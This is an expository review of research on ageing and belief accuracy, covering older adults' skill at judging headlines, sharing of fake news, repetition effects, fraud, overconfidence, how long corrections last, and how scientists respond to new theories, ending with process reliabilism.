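The older participants therefore accepted true headlines about as often as the younger ones did, and their whole advantage came from rejecting false ones. This advantage would be smaller in everyday life, where false stories are a small share of the news, but unlike Ruth's scepticism, it would not become a disadvantage.

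The same pattern appears in three surveys from 2018, in which 8,730 Americans rated the accuracy of published political headlines from 1 to 4. Lyons (2023) reanalysed the surveys in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*. According to its full results appendix, people aged 60 and over rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than people under 30 did, and mainstream headlines only 0.03 points lower, which was not a significant difference.

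Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies may be better with computers than most people their age, and perhaps better informed. In their own results, participants from one recruitment website had better discernment than those from another by 0.60, which is more than the coefficient for age. But comparisons of online and offline studies suggest that older people recruited online may differ only slightly from others their age.

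Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, used the same 2018 surveys, which the polling company YouGov had designed to represent the US population. They also found that older people rated false headlines as less accurate than younger people did, but they found no clear difference in discernment between the two groups. It is therefore fairly safe to say that older Americans are no worse than younger ones at judging headlines, but less certain that they are better.

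Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, a 2025 study by Kyrychenko and colleagues with participants in 24 countries, found that Generation Z was more vulnerable to misinformation, according to a summary by the University of British Columbia. Members of Generation Z judged an average of 16.42 out of 20 headlines correctly, compared with 17.58 for millennials, 17.86 for Generation X and 17.84 for baby boomers, according to ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?* But participants chose to take the test, which was only in English, and 79% described themselves as liberal. Baby boomers who take an online quiz about misinformation probably follow the news more closely than most people their age.

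*Age differences in susceptibility to stroke-related health misinformation on social media* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested how 320 adults in China judged claims about strokes. It found no overall age difference in how readily people accepted the claims. Younger adults who had had a stroke, or whose relative had, accepted claims more readily than other younger adults, so personal experience does not always make people more careful. However, nearly all the participants were aged 21 to 30 or 41 to 50, so the study provides no evidence about old age.

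### How much false news do older people share?

*Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) linked a survey to the Facebook posts of 1,191 Americans during the 2016 election campaign. People over 65 shared an average of 0.75 articles from fake news sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. The over-65s shared nearly seven times as many as the youngest group after adjustment for ideology, education, the number of links people posted and other factors.

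The figure of seven is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 29. When Guess and colleagues used another list of fake news sites, the over-65s shared about three times as many articles as the youngest group, with an interval from about 1.6 to 6. These results are good evidence that older Americans shared more fake news, but not of how much more.

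In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter records. They used posts from the accounts each person followed to estimate what that person could have seen. Among the political links people could have seen, the share from fake news sources rose with age in every political group, from the extreme left to the extreme right. Older people were also more likely to share links from these sources, but the effect was small.

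The pattern also appears with health information. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* reports a study by Lyons and colleagues that combined surveys with the browsing histories of more than 1,000 people. Those over 60 were substantially more likely than younger people to be exposed to misleading health websites.

### A few people do most of the sharing

Older people share more false headlines even though they judge headlines at least as well as anyone else. Part of the explanation is that most of them share none. In Guess and colleagues' sample, 91.5% of people shared nothing from a fake news site. Thirteen people shared five or more articles each, including one who shared 50. The published counts imply that these 13 accounted for between about half and 70% of all the sharing.

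Sharing was even more concentrated on Twitter, where 0.1% of the accounts in Grinberg and colleagues' data, or about 16 people, did 80% of it. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) examined 664,391 voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, did 80% of the sharing. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average person in the sample. Most of their posts were reposts. The study found no evidence of widespread automation among them, although up to 7% may have been bots, compared with about 1% of the whole sample.

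When so few people do the sharing, an age group's average is a poor guide to its typical member. For example, 1,000 older people would share an average of 0.75 false articles each if ten of them shared 75 each and the other 990 shared none.

But this doesn't explain why the heaviest sharers tend to be older. It also doesn't explain why ordinary older users had more fake news in their feeds, because Grinberg and colleagues excluded the most extreme 1% of accounts before comparing ages.

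### Is the cause a lack of digital skill?

Older people might find it harder to recognise an imitation news site, or might not know how to check a story online. If so, training should help. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* describes a 2022 study by Moore and Hancock of an online course for people aged 60 and over. The 143 people who took it improved from 64% to 85% at telling real from fake news, while a comparison group of 238 went from 55% to 57%. The chance that someone on the course would look something up before judging a headline rose from 4% to 71%.

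The two groups were already nine points apart before the course, so those who took it may have been more capable or more eager to learn. Even if the course works, young people might benefit just as much. A lack of these skills would explain the age difference only if older people lacked them more than younger people do.

Lyons and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving half of the participants in one survey ten brief tips for spotting false news. The tips improved discernment overall, but there was no sign that they helped older people more than younger ones. Lyons and colleagues take this as evidence against digital skill as the main explanation. However, their surveys did not measure digital skill, and a list of tips may not help someone who doesn't understand, for example, why a website keeps showing them the same kind of story.

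### Partisanship

Lyons and colleagues think political loyalty explains more. In their surveys, older Americans were more attached to their party and more hostile to the other one. They also showed more congeniality bias, the tendency to believe news that suits one's own side.

This matters especially for hyperpartisan news, which presents real facts in a misleading way, such as a headline that calls a routine budget cut an attack on veterans. Fact-checkers often can't label such stories false, so experiments that use only clearly true and clearly false headlines leave them out. But many of the websites in the browsing and sharing studies publish them.

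Lyons and colleagues report that older people rated hyperpartisan headlines as more accurate than younger people did. This result seems fragile, because in the appendix to Lyons's 2023 paper, which used the same surveys, the difference was only 0.03 points and not significant. There is more consistent evidence that older people favour stories that suit their own side. A Harvard Gazette (2026) report on a lecture by Lyons also attributes the gap between what older people can identify and what they share to partisanship and congeniality bias.

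Guess and colleagues found that the age difference in sharing remained after they adjusted for party and ideology. Partisanship could still explain the difference, because two people can vote for the same party while only one of them hates the other party.

If partisanship is the main cause, declining fluid intelligence probably isn't. Better reasoning doesn't seem to protect people from congeniality bias either. In Sultan and colleagues' data, people with high CRT scores had better discernment but were also slightly more biased than others towards headlines that suited their politics. The researchers advise caution because the effect was small and large studies have failed to find it.

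### Sharing is not the same as believing

Experimenters ask people whether a headline is accurate, which makes them think about accuracy. People scrolling through Facebook aren't asked this, and they may share a story because it is funny, because it will annoy people they dislike, or to stay in touch with a cousin.

*Who shares fake news on social media?* tested this in six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, using an article that falsely claimed a vaccine causes infertility. About two-thirds of the sharing was accidental. People were also much less likely to share the article than to say they would. So neither what people share nor what they say they would share is a good measure of what they believe.

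Studies of real behaviour also usually identify fake news by website rather than by article. Guess and colleagues counted every article from the disreputable sites on their list as fake news, including any that were accurate. They could not tell whether people realised they were sharing fake news.

Even so, people who see more false news can end up with more false beliefs, even if they are better at judging it. Suppose a woman of 70 sees 50 false stories in a month and believes 20% of them, while her grandson sees 20 and believes 30%. She rejects a larger share of the false stories, but she ends the month with ten new false beliefs to his six. Experiments that show everyone the same headlines can't detect this difference, which may be the main way in which older people's beliefs about the news are less accurate.

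### Does repetition mislead older people more?

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have come across it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

If older people deliberate less, they should rely more on this feeling of ease. But they also know more, so they should more often be able to recognise that a familiar statement is wrong.

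Brashier and colleagues tested these predictions in 2017. In two experiments, younger and older adults read false statements and later judged the truth of repeated and new ones. The researchers then checked which of the relevant facts each person knew. For example, someone might read twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and later show that they know it is the Pacific. Repetition made false statements more believable to younger adults even when they knew the right answer, but to older adults only when they didn't.

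Lyons's 2023 paper seems to show the opposite. Participants rated eight headlines and then, about two weeks later, rated all 16, including the eight they had already seen. These were the average ratings of false headlines, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"):

| Age | New headlines | Repeated headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 0.05 |
| 60 and over | 1.83 | 1.98 | 0.15 |

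Repetition raised the older group's belief in false headlines three times as much as the younger group's. But older people still found repeated false headlines less believable than younger people found new ones. Repetition also raised the older group's ratings of mainstream headlines, from 2.60 to 2.72, so it hardly changed how well they told false headlines from mainstream ones.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of claims. Brashier's participants could often check a statement against something they had learned years before. A headline about what a senator did last week is new to everyone, so general knowledge helps less, and older people may rely on familiarity at least as much as younger people do.

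A single repetition had a small effect, but people may see a popular false story many times. If each repetition had the same effect, then after three repetitions the over-60s would find false headlines more believable than the under-30s did (2.28 against 2.19). The effect probably shrinks with each repetition, so this might never happen. But older people follow more news than younger people do, so they have more chances to see the same story again.

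It is also unclear whether weaker deliberation is why repetition affects older people more. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that hurrying people made them worse at telling true news from false. If people fall back on familiarity when they can't deliberate, hurrying them should also have made familiarity influence them more, but it influenced them slightly less.

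### Fraud

Many people assume that older people are easy targets for fraud. To find out whether they are, we need to know how many people fraudsters approach, how many of those lose money, and how many victims report it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people of each age:

| | Aged 70 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters approach | 600 | 300 |
| Lose money | 30 | 30 |
| Report the loss | 15 | 6 |

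Official records would show two and a half times as many older victims as younger ones, although the true numbers are the same. Anyone relying on these records would wrongly conclude that older people are more gullible, when a younger person who is approached is twice as likely to be deceived (10% against 5%).

Figures on real fraud are hard to interpret. In the US Federal Trade Commission's data for 2023, 44% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud said they had lost money, compared with 25% of people in their seventies. Older people may be better at spotting fraud, or they may just be more likely to report attempts that failed. Among those who lost money, the median loss was $480 for people in their twenties, about $800 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those 80 and over. Older people tend to have more savings, so their larger losses don't show that they were easier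 to deceive.

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer reviewed the research in 2014 and found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud affects older people disproportionately. A 2017 meta-analysis by Burnes and colleagues estimated that about 5.4% of older Americans become victims of fraud each year. Without a comparable figure for younger adults, we cannot tell from this estimate whether age makes people more vulnerable.

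To avoid relying on victims' reports, researchers in Chicago imitated a fraud (Yu et al., 2023). They pretended to be from a government agency and contacted 644 older people, whose average age was about 85. About 69% did not respond, 15% responded but were suspicious, and 16% responded without showing suspicion. This last group might have been in danger from a real fraudster, but the experiment had no younger group for comparison.

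### Does fluid intelligence predict false beliefs among older people?

If declining fluid intelligence leads to false beliefs, older people with lower fluid intelligence should hold more of them than others their age. There is some evidence of this from research on fraud. In 2014, James, Boyle and Bennett found that among 639 older people without dementia, those with lower cognitive ability were more susceptible to scams. But they measured susceptibility with a short questionnaire on attitudes and habits, such as answering calls from strangers. They also measured cognitive ability in general, so the result is not specific to fluid intelligence.

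Researchers have studied the question more directly for paranormal beliefs, such as belief in ghosts or clairvoyance. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* (Dean, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 71 studies with 20,993 participants. About two-thirds of the studies linked paranormal belief to worse performance on some cognitive measure, but the results for intelligence were mixed. In 1998, Smith and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of abstract pattern puzzles held fewer paranormal beliefs. Stuart-Hamilton and colleagues used a similar test with people whose average age was 71 and found no relationship.

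Dean and colleagues suggest that the participants' ages may partly explain this conflict. This is plausible, because many people of 71 made up their minds about ghosts decades before they took the test. But a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the relationship changes with age, because the second study may have missed a weak relationship. The studies in the review also reported an average of 43 significance tests each, usually without correcting for multiple tests, so some of the links they found are probably due to chance.

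Dean and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which Dudley had some participants rehearse a five-digit number while they answered a questionnaire on paranormal belief. These participants reported more belief than those who rehearsed nothing. A lasting decline in working memory might have the same effect, in which case older people should believe in the paranormal more than younger people do. Several studies have found the reverse. The age differences are small and inconsistent, and they could be cohort effects.

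People who score higher on the CRT are better at telling true news from false. Older people tend to score lower, yet they are at least as good at this, so something else must make up for the difference. Sultan and colleagues suggest accumulated knowledge, a richer vocabulary, interest in the news or better use of cues such as the source. Their age coefficient of 0.38 is adjusted for CRT score, so older people's actual advantage is probably smaller.

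According to the Harvard Gazette, Lyons found that cognitive reflection predicts discernment less well in older adults, who rely more on prior knowledge. This would help explain why a decline in reasoning does so little harm to their discernment. Lyons's *Dubious News and the Aging American*, a summary of the same research, reports that older adults have fairly high news literacy and reflectiveness, but that these do not reliably predict how they behave online. Overall, the evidence that lower fluid intelligence gives older people more false beliefs is weak, though it is stronger for fraud than for news or the paranormal.

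### Which beliefs are less accurate?

Beliefs about recent events that people saw depend heavily on memory, so they are a likely place to find an age difference. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, read a description that contains some false details, and later say what they saw. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* found no significant age difference in how far the false details misled people. Younger adults accepted 58% of the false details that the description had suggested and 32% of other false details. The older group in the first experiment accepted 61% and 29%, respectively.

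*Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation*, a study of 60 participants, found that older adults chose the suggested false detail 52% of the time and younger adults 36%. Older adults also chose the true detail less often, 36% of the time compared with 57%. When participants did not choose the true detail, the older group chose the suggested one about 80% of the time and the younger group about 84%. So the older adults seem to have remembered less of what they saw, but not to have been more suggestible once they had forgotten it.

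Memory for what happened therefore seems to matter here in the same way as knowledge does for repeated statements. Older people are as good as younger people, and sometimes better, at rejecting false claims that conflict with something they know, and they accept true headlines about as often. Their beliefs are more likely to be wrong when they have forgotten the relevant facts or never knew them, when they keep seeing the same unfamiliar claim, or when a slanted story favors their political side.

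Much less is known about the very old. Nutakor (2025), in *The Impact of Trust in Health Information Sources on Cancer Beliefs*, analysed a survey of Americans aged 60 and over and found that those 85 and over had about twice the odds of believing that everything causes cancer. This is a single result from a study that tested many relationships and was reported in a short conference abstract, and agreeing that "everything causes cancer" may express weariness with health advice more than a factual belief. Still, the results of the headline experiments may not apply to people of that age, because most participants were far younger than 85.

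## Do older people notice and correct their mistaken beliefs?

People aged 75 formed many of their beliefs decades ago, so a later decline in fluid intelligence can only affect whether they revise those beliefs.

Some beliefs are wrong because the person reasoned badly when forming them. A man who decided at 25 that a make of car is unreliable, because his uncle's kept breaking down, could have seen even then that one car is very little evidence. Others were well founded and true until the facts changed. Someone who learned at school in 1965 that most of the world's people live in the countryside was right until about 2007, when the urban population overtook the rural one. Better reasoning at the start would have prevented the mistake about the car but not the one about the countryside.

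Outdated beliefs build up with time, even in people who are good at revising them. Suppose 1% of the facts people learn go out of date each year, and people of all ages notice half of the changes. Of the facts a person learned ten years ago, about 10% will have changed (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so about 5% of those beliefs will be out of date. For facts learned 50 years ago, about 40% will have changed, and about 20% of the beliefs will be out of date. So even if older people hold more outdated beliefs, this doesn't show that they have become worse at changing their minds.

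### Do older people know which of their answers are wrong?

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which you are surer of your answers than their accuracy justifies. It is different from being unable to tell your right answers from your wrong ones. Suppose Helen and Frank each answer 20 questions and get 15 right. Helen is 75% sure of every answer. Frank is 100% sure of his right answers and 80% sure of his wrong ones.

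Helen is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell from her confidence which five answers are wrong. Frank's average confidence is 95%, so he is overconfident by 20 points, but he will find all five mistakes if he looks up the answers he is least sure of. He may not bother, though, because he is still 80% sure of those answers.

Research on whether age affects either ability has produced mixed results, according to a recent review, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). One problem is that the results depend on how well people do the task. If older people remember so little of a list that they are nearly guessing, their confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however good they are at judging their own memory.

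Older people are good at judging their own answers when the questions are about general knowledge. Dahl, Allwood and Hagberg (2009), in *The Realism in Older People's Confidence Judgments*, tested 1,384 people aged 60 to 93 and found no age differences in calibration or in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Doubly blessed*, a study of vocabulary, older adults knew more words than young adults and were better calibrated, but all age groups were equally good at telling which of their answers were right.

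Older people seem to be worse at noticing their mistakes when a task requires reasoning. *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* reports that older adults were only slightly overconfident on a test of crystallized intelligence, within the range researchers consider good calibration, but much more overconfident on a test of fluid intelligence. Similarly, Prowse Turner found that older adults judged arguments less accurately than younger adults but were about as confident.

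Older people may be overconfident in their reasoning because they judge it by how good it used to be. Another possible explanation is that nearly everyone overestimates their performance on hard tasks. Someone who gets two questions out of ten right can overestimate their score by up to eight but underestimate it by only two. If older people find reasoning tests harder, they will tend to be more overconfident on them, even if their self-knowledge is as good as ever.

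To get round this problem, Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, made the task equally hard for everyone. People aged 18 to 84 saw two brief displays of striped patches, decided which one contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer adjusted the contrast so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Among the 53 people in this analysis, the older participants were, the less reliably their confidence indicated whether they were right (a correlation of -0.38).

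Palmer and colleagues did not find this in a memory test (-0.06), but only 38 people took it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.38 to 0.26, so age could affect memory judgements as much as visual judgements, or not at all. Neither measure was clearly related to IQ, though only about 30 people had both scores.

A larger online study, *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, tested memory and perception in people aged 18 to 83. In both areas, people of all ages were equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Older people were less confident than younger people, although they performed just as well.

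Judgements about other people may be an exception. In *The Aging of the Social Mind*, people were asked to interpret social situations, and older adults made relatively more mistakes while feeling very confident. People are least likely to correct these mistakes, because they see no reason to check. For example, a grandfather who is certain that his daughter-in-law dislikes him is unlikely to ask her.

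### Does overconfidence grow with age?

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) reports five studies in which participants guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. Older participants guessed as accurately as younger ones and were no more likely to overestimate their scores. But they tended to be surer of their guesses, and Prims and Moore concluded that experience may increase people's confidence in what they know without improving their calibration.

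The studies' main measure doesn't support this very well. Participants estimated how likely another person was to have got each possible score, from 0 to 10. Older people spread their probabilities over a narrower range of scores, with a correlation of 0.11 across the first four studies. However, the average participant spread them too widely and would have been better calibrated with a little more certainty.

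The results for people's own scores are more worrying. In the fourth study, 783 participants were on average 34% sure that they had estimated their own score exactly, but only 12% had, so they were overconfident by 22 percentage points. Confidence also rose with age (r = 0.24).

From the published standard deviations of about 29 points for confidence and 16 years for age, this correlation of 0.24 means that each extra year of age goes with roughly 0.4 points more confidence (0.24 × 29 ÷ 16). If the relationship is linear, average confidence would be about 29% at age 30 and 47% at age 70. If people of both ages were right 12% of the time, the 30-year-olds would be overconfident by 17 points and the 70-year-olds by 35.

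Declining fluid intelligence doesn't seem to explain the link between age and certainty about other people's results. In the fifth study, 305 business school graduates aged 21 to 94 also took a short test of abstract pattern puzzles. Older graduates scored lower, but adjusting for these scores hardly changed the link.

Age differences also depend on how researchers ask about confidence. Instead of giving a percentage, people can give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, such as "between 1,500 and 2,500 miles" for the length of a river. Most people's ranges are too narrow. Prims and Moore report that a 2008 study by Hansson, Rönnlund and colleagues found that older people looked more overconfident than younger ones when they gave ranges. But when Prims and Moore asked people to give ranges for the area of a shape, they found no age difference. In their fourth study, the ranges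 contained the right answer only 39% of the time instead of 90%, and older people did no worse than younger ones.

The evidence that people generally become more overconfident with age is therefore weak. There is better evidence that they become overconfident about particular skills that have declined without their noticing, and managing money may be one of them.

### Financial knowledge and confidence

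*Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (Finke, Howe and Huston, 2017) found that Americans' knowledge of basic financial concepts fell steadily after age 60, but their confidence in making financial decisions did not. The study gave more than 3,850 people aged 60 and over 16 multiple-choice questions about basic finance, borrowing, investing and insurance, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cognitive declines + increased confidence = financial mistakes* (2016), which reports that confidence rose slightly with age.

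Average scores fell by half between 65 and 85, according to Newswise. A fall from 10 out of 16 to 5, for example, would leave scores close to guessing if each question had four possible answers. An earlier version of the research put the decline at about 1% a year. If this means one percentage point, scores would fall by 20 points between those ages, which is half only if 65-year-olds averaged 40%. Both sources report a decline, but its exact size is less clear.

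The study was cross-sectional, so the oldest people may never have known some of the answers. Finke and colleagues argue against such a cohort effect because scores fell at nearly the same rate among men, people who owned shares and people with degrees. But a cohort effect would also produce similar declines in all these groups if schools and employers began to teach everyone more about money, so that each generation knew more than the one before.

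Some evidence points to a real decline in ability. Newswise reports that scores on problem-solving and memory could account for the fall in financial literacy. It also reports that older Americans were more likely than younger ones to have life insurance but less likely to answer basic questions about it. Many of them presumably understood their policies better when they bought them.

*Overconfidence among beginners* found that financial knowledge rises slowly throughout adulthood, contrary to Finke and colleagues' results. It also found that people's ratings of their own financial knowledge rise sharply in early adulthood, level off, and rise again late in life. Neither study suggests that people become less confident about money in old age.

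It is harder to say how many of these people are overconfident, because Finke and colleagues asked how confident people felt about making good financial decisions, not how many of the 16 questions they expected to get right. An 85-year-old widow with a state pension, a paid-off house and one savings account may be right to feel confident even if she can't explain what a bond fund is, though she would be in trouble if somebody persuaded her to buy one.

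Overconfidence is not always harmful. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes research in which people who overrated their knowledge of retirement planning did more planning and were better at avoiding unnecessary fees in hypothetical investments. People who think they are bad with money may avoid even opening letters from their pension company.

### How long do corrections last?

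People often don't have to notice their own mistakes, because a doctor, a newspaper or a grandchild points them out, but the correction then has to last. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) tested whether corrections last in 93 students and 109 people aged 50 to 87.

Participants rated how much they believed 40 statements, from 0 to 10. Half of the statements were true and half were common myths, such as the claim that liars give themselves away by physical signs. After each rating, participants learned whether the statement was true, with either a brief label or several sentences of explanation. They then rated all the statements again immediately, half an hour later or a week later. Some of the older participants did so after three weeks.

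The corrections worked well at first. A week later, students and older adults still believed the true statements about as much as they had after half an hour, but their belief in the myths had begun to rise again. Even after three weeks, it was still below its original level on average, so correcting the myths did more good than harm. Answers to indirect questions, such as what percentage of lies a detective can catch from physical signs, followed the same pattern.

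Swire and colleagues attribute this to the difference between familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is the quick sense of having come across a statement before. Recollection is memory for the details, including who said it and whether it was true. Recollection fades faster than familiarity and declines more with age.

Suppose a 55-year-old woman has a 50% chance of recollecting a correction after three weeks, and her 80-year-old mother has a 30% chance. When they can't recollect it, they go by familiarity and believe the statement 80% of the time. The daughter will then believe 40% of the myths (0.5 × 0.8) and the mother 56% (0.7 × 0.8). For true statements, recollection and familiarity both favour the right answer, so the daughter will believe 90% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and the mother 86% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8). Because of her poorer memory, the mother believes 16 percentage points more of the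 myths than her daughter does, but only four points fewer of the true statements.

As this explanation predicts, people aged 65 and over believed the corrected myths more than those aged 50 to 64 did. But the study didn't establish that the older group forgot the corrections faster, because Swire and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the gap between the groups over time. They had only about 14 people from each age group at each delay, so they could easily have missed an increase.

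The over-65s also changed their minds less about the true statements, and Swire and colleagues say that this difference appeared immediately. Familiarity can't explain it, since familiarity should have helped people believe the true statements. Some of the older participants may have been less willing to believe the experimenters.

Swire and colleagues also found that detailed explanations kept beliefs accurate for longer than brief labels did among people aged 50 to 64, but not among those 65 and over. This difference between the age groups was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), so it is too early to conclude that explaining things to older people doesn't help.

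An earlier experiment, by Skurnik and colleagues in 2005, suggested that corrections could be especially risky for older people. The more often older adults heard that a health claim was false, the more likely they were to remember it as true three days later. Swire and colleagues point out that all of the claims were true, so some participants may have had good reason to distrust the corrections. The experiment also didn't measure what people believed beforehand.

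Swire and colleagues recommend repeating important corrections and concentrating on what is true. Someone whose mother keeps taking her old dose of a medicine could therefore write "one tablet, mornings only" on the box. Writing "not two tablets any more" would keep the old dose familiar, and she would have to remember the "not".

### How often do adults change their minds?

Experiments last for weeks, but older people may have held a view for 50 years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined how views change over longer periods, using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Participants answered the same questions three times over four years.

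Asking a person the same question three times is enough to separate a lasting change of mind from a passing one. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 7 in 2006 and at 4 in 2008. The best prediction for 2010 is 4 if something has changed her mind, but 3 if she has a settled view of about 3 and her answers vary with her mood. Kiley and Vaisey examined which prediction fitted better across the survey. The results varied between questions but were more consistent with settled views, and most of the apparent changes did not last.

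Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. But it was rare among adults in general, so a 75-year-old whose politics haven't changed in years may not be much more stubborn than a typical 45-year-old. It would be a mistake to attribute older people's stable views mainly to declining reasoning, because people whose reasoning has hardly declined also seldom change theirs.

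Four years is short enough that a slow drift over 20 years could look like stability. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six longer-running surveys and concluded that change remains possible throughout life. It notes growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life events. Retirement and widowhood are major life events that mostly happen to older people.

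Neither study provides much evidence about whether people correct their mistakes. Many survey questions are about values, such as how important it is for children to obey their parents, and people can learn new facts without having any reason to change their answers. Someone who holds the same values for 60 years can still quickly correct a factual belief, such as what time a bus leaves, when the timetable changes.

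### Do old scientists resist new theories?

Scientific theories are a better test, because later evidence often shows who was right. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. This is now called Planck's principle.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution. The scientists who rejected the theory were about ten years older on average than those who accepted it. But age accounted for less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, so it was a weak predictor of whether a scientist accepted evolution.

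Later research gives the principle even less support. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869, which found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. It also describes research that found older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, earlier than younger ones. An established professor may be able to risk supporting a controversial theory when someone looking for a first job can't.

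Old scientists could hold back their fields even if they aren't unusually stubborn. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while other scientists published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. In a 2015 version of the study, which covered 452 deaths, the number of papers by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average.

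This study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, though people often cite it as proof of Planck's principle. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. That could happen even if the leader would have welcomed the challenge, because the leader's friends may review the papers and hand out the grants. The leaders also died prematurely, so the effect comes from their standing in the field and not necessarily from old age.

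There is better evidence that older scientists work less with new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analysed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. The teams most likely to do so had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually supervises it. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports research in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones, a pattern the researchers call a "nostalgia effect".

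People who keep using an old idea may still accept a new one. A biochemist who has spent 30 years mastering a technique may believe everything a younger colleague says about its replacement and still do more useful work with the old one. If the biochemist is five years from retirement, spending two of those years learning the new method may not be worthwhile.

Pittwire's example is Einstein, who transformed physics in his twenties and later argued against quantum mechanics. Most physicists think he was wrong. But in 1935, when he was 56, he and two younger colleagues published an objection that drew attention to entanglement, a link between distant particles. Experiments later confirmed entanglement, and quantum computers now depend on it. People who wrongly oppose a new theory can still help their field by finding what the theory has to explain.

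### When is it a mistake not to change your mind?

Most new theories are wrong, so someone who resists all of them may be right more often than someone who accepts them readily. Suppose two doctors each hear 100 claims that contradict their beliefs. The open-minded doctor accepts 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, while the cautious doctor accepts 30% and 5%.

If only ten of the claims are true, the open-minded doctor misses four of them and accepts 18 false ones, making 22 mistakes. The cautious doctor misses seven and accepts four or five false ones, making about 12. As with headlines, caution becomes a disadvantage if most of the claims are true. The same caution that helps with miracle diets is therefore a disadvantage with official changes to drug doses, most of which are correct.

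The cautious doctor in this example is slightly better than the open-minded one at telling true claims from false ones. The cautious doctor accepts true claims six times as readily as false ones, compared with three times for the open-minded doctor. Resistance does the most damage when it is unrelated to the evidence, as when someone rejects every new claim in the same way or forgets each correction within a month.

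Holding a belief for a long time can be a reason to trust it, if the person would have found out by now that it was wrong. A woman who has walked the same path for 40 years would have found out if she were wrong about where it leads. But she could believe for just as long that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon without finding out that it isn't.

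## How much should a person's age count when judging whether a belief is reliable?

Suppose a retired nurse of 75 glances at a neighbour's rash and says it is shingles. The neighbour knows her age, her old job, and that she answered without stopping to think. Is her age a reason to doubt her?

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a theory philosophers call process reliabilism. Wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often lead to error, so they don't justify the beliefs they produce. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually do. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it in the distance.

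Goldman doesn't require people to be able to explain why their beliefs are justified. If the nurse is nearly always right about rashes, she is justified in believing that this one is shingles, even if she can't say how she can tell. But her judgement looks rather like a hunch, and Goldman counts hunches as unreliable.

### Which process produced the belief?

The nurse's judgement happened only once, and a single event can't be right 80% of the time. Only a kind of process can, and her judgement belongs to many kinds. With invented figures, they might look like this:

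| Description of the process | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Intuition | 60% |
| Intuition at 75 | 57% |
| Identifying a rash by eye | 70% |
| A nurse's recognition of a familiar illness | 95% |

All four descriptions fit the same judgement, so under process reliabilism we can't tell whether the nurse's belief is justified until we know which one to use. This is called the generality problem. Goldman noticed it, and Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it defeats the theory.

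Conee and Feldman's main example is a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief can be described as visual, tree-identifying, daytime or indoor, and these types of process differ widely in reliability. Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing among such descriptions, because without one, anyone can pick the description that gives the verdict they already had in mind.

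Everyday descriptions are too broad to provide this rule. A quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden, but not to tell how many leaves it has. "Intuition at 75" is too broad in the same way, since it covers both the nurse's judgements about rashes and her guesses about the stock market.

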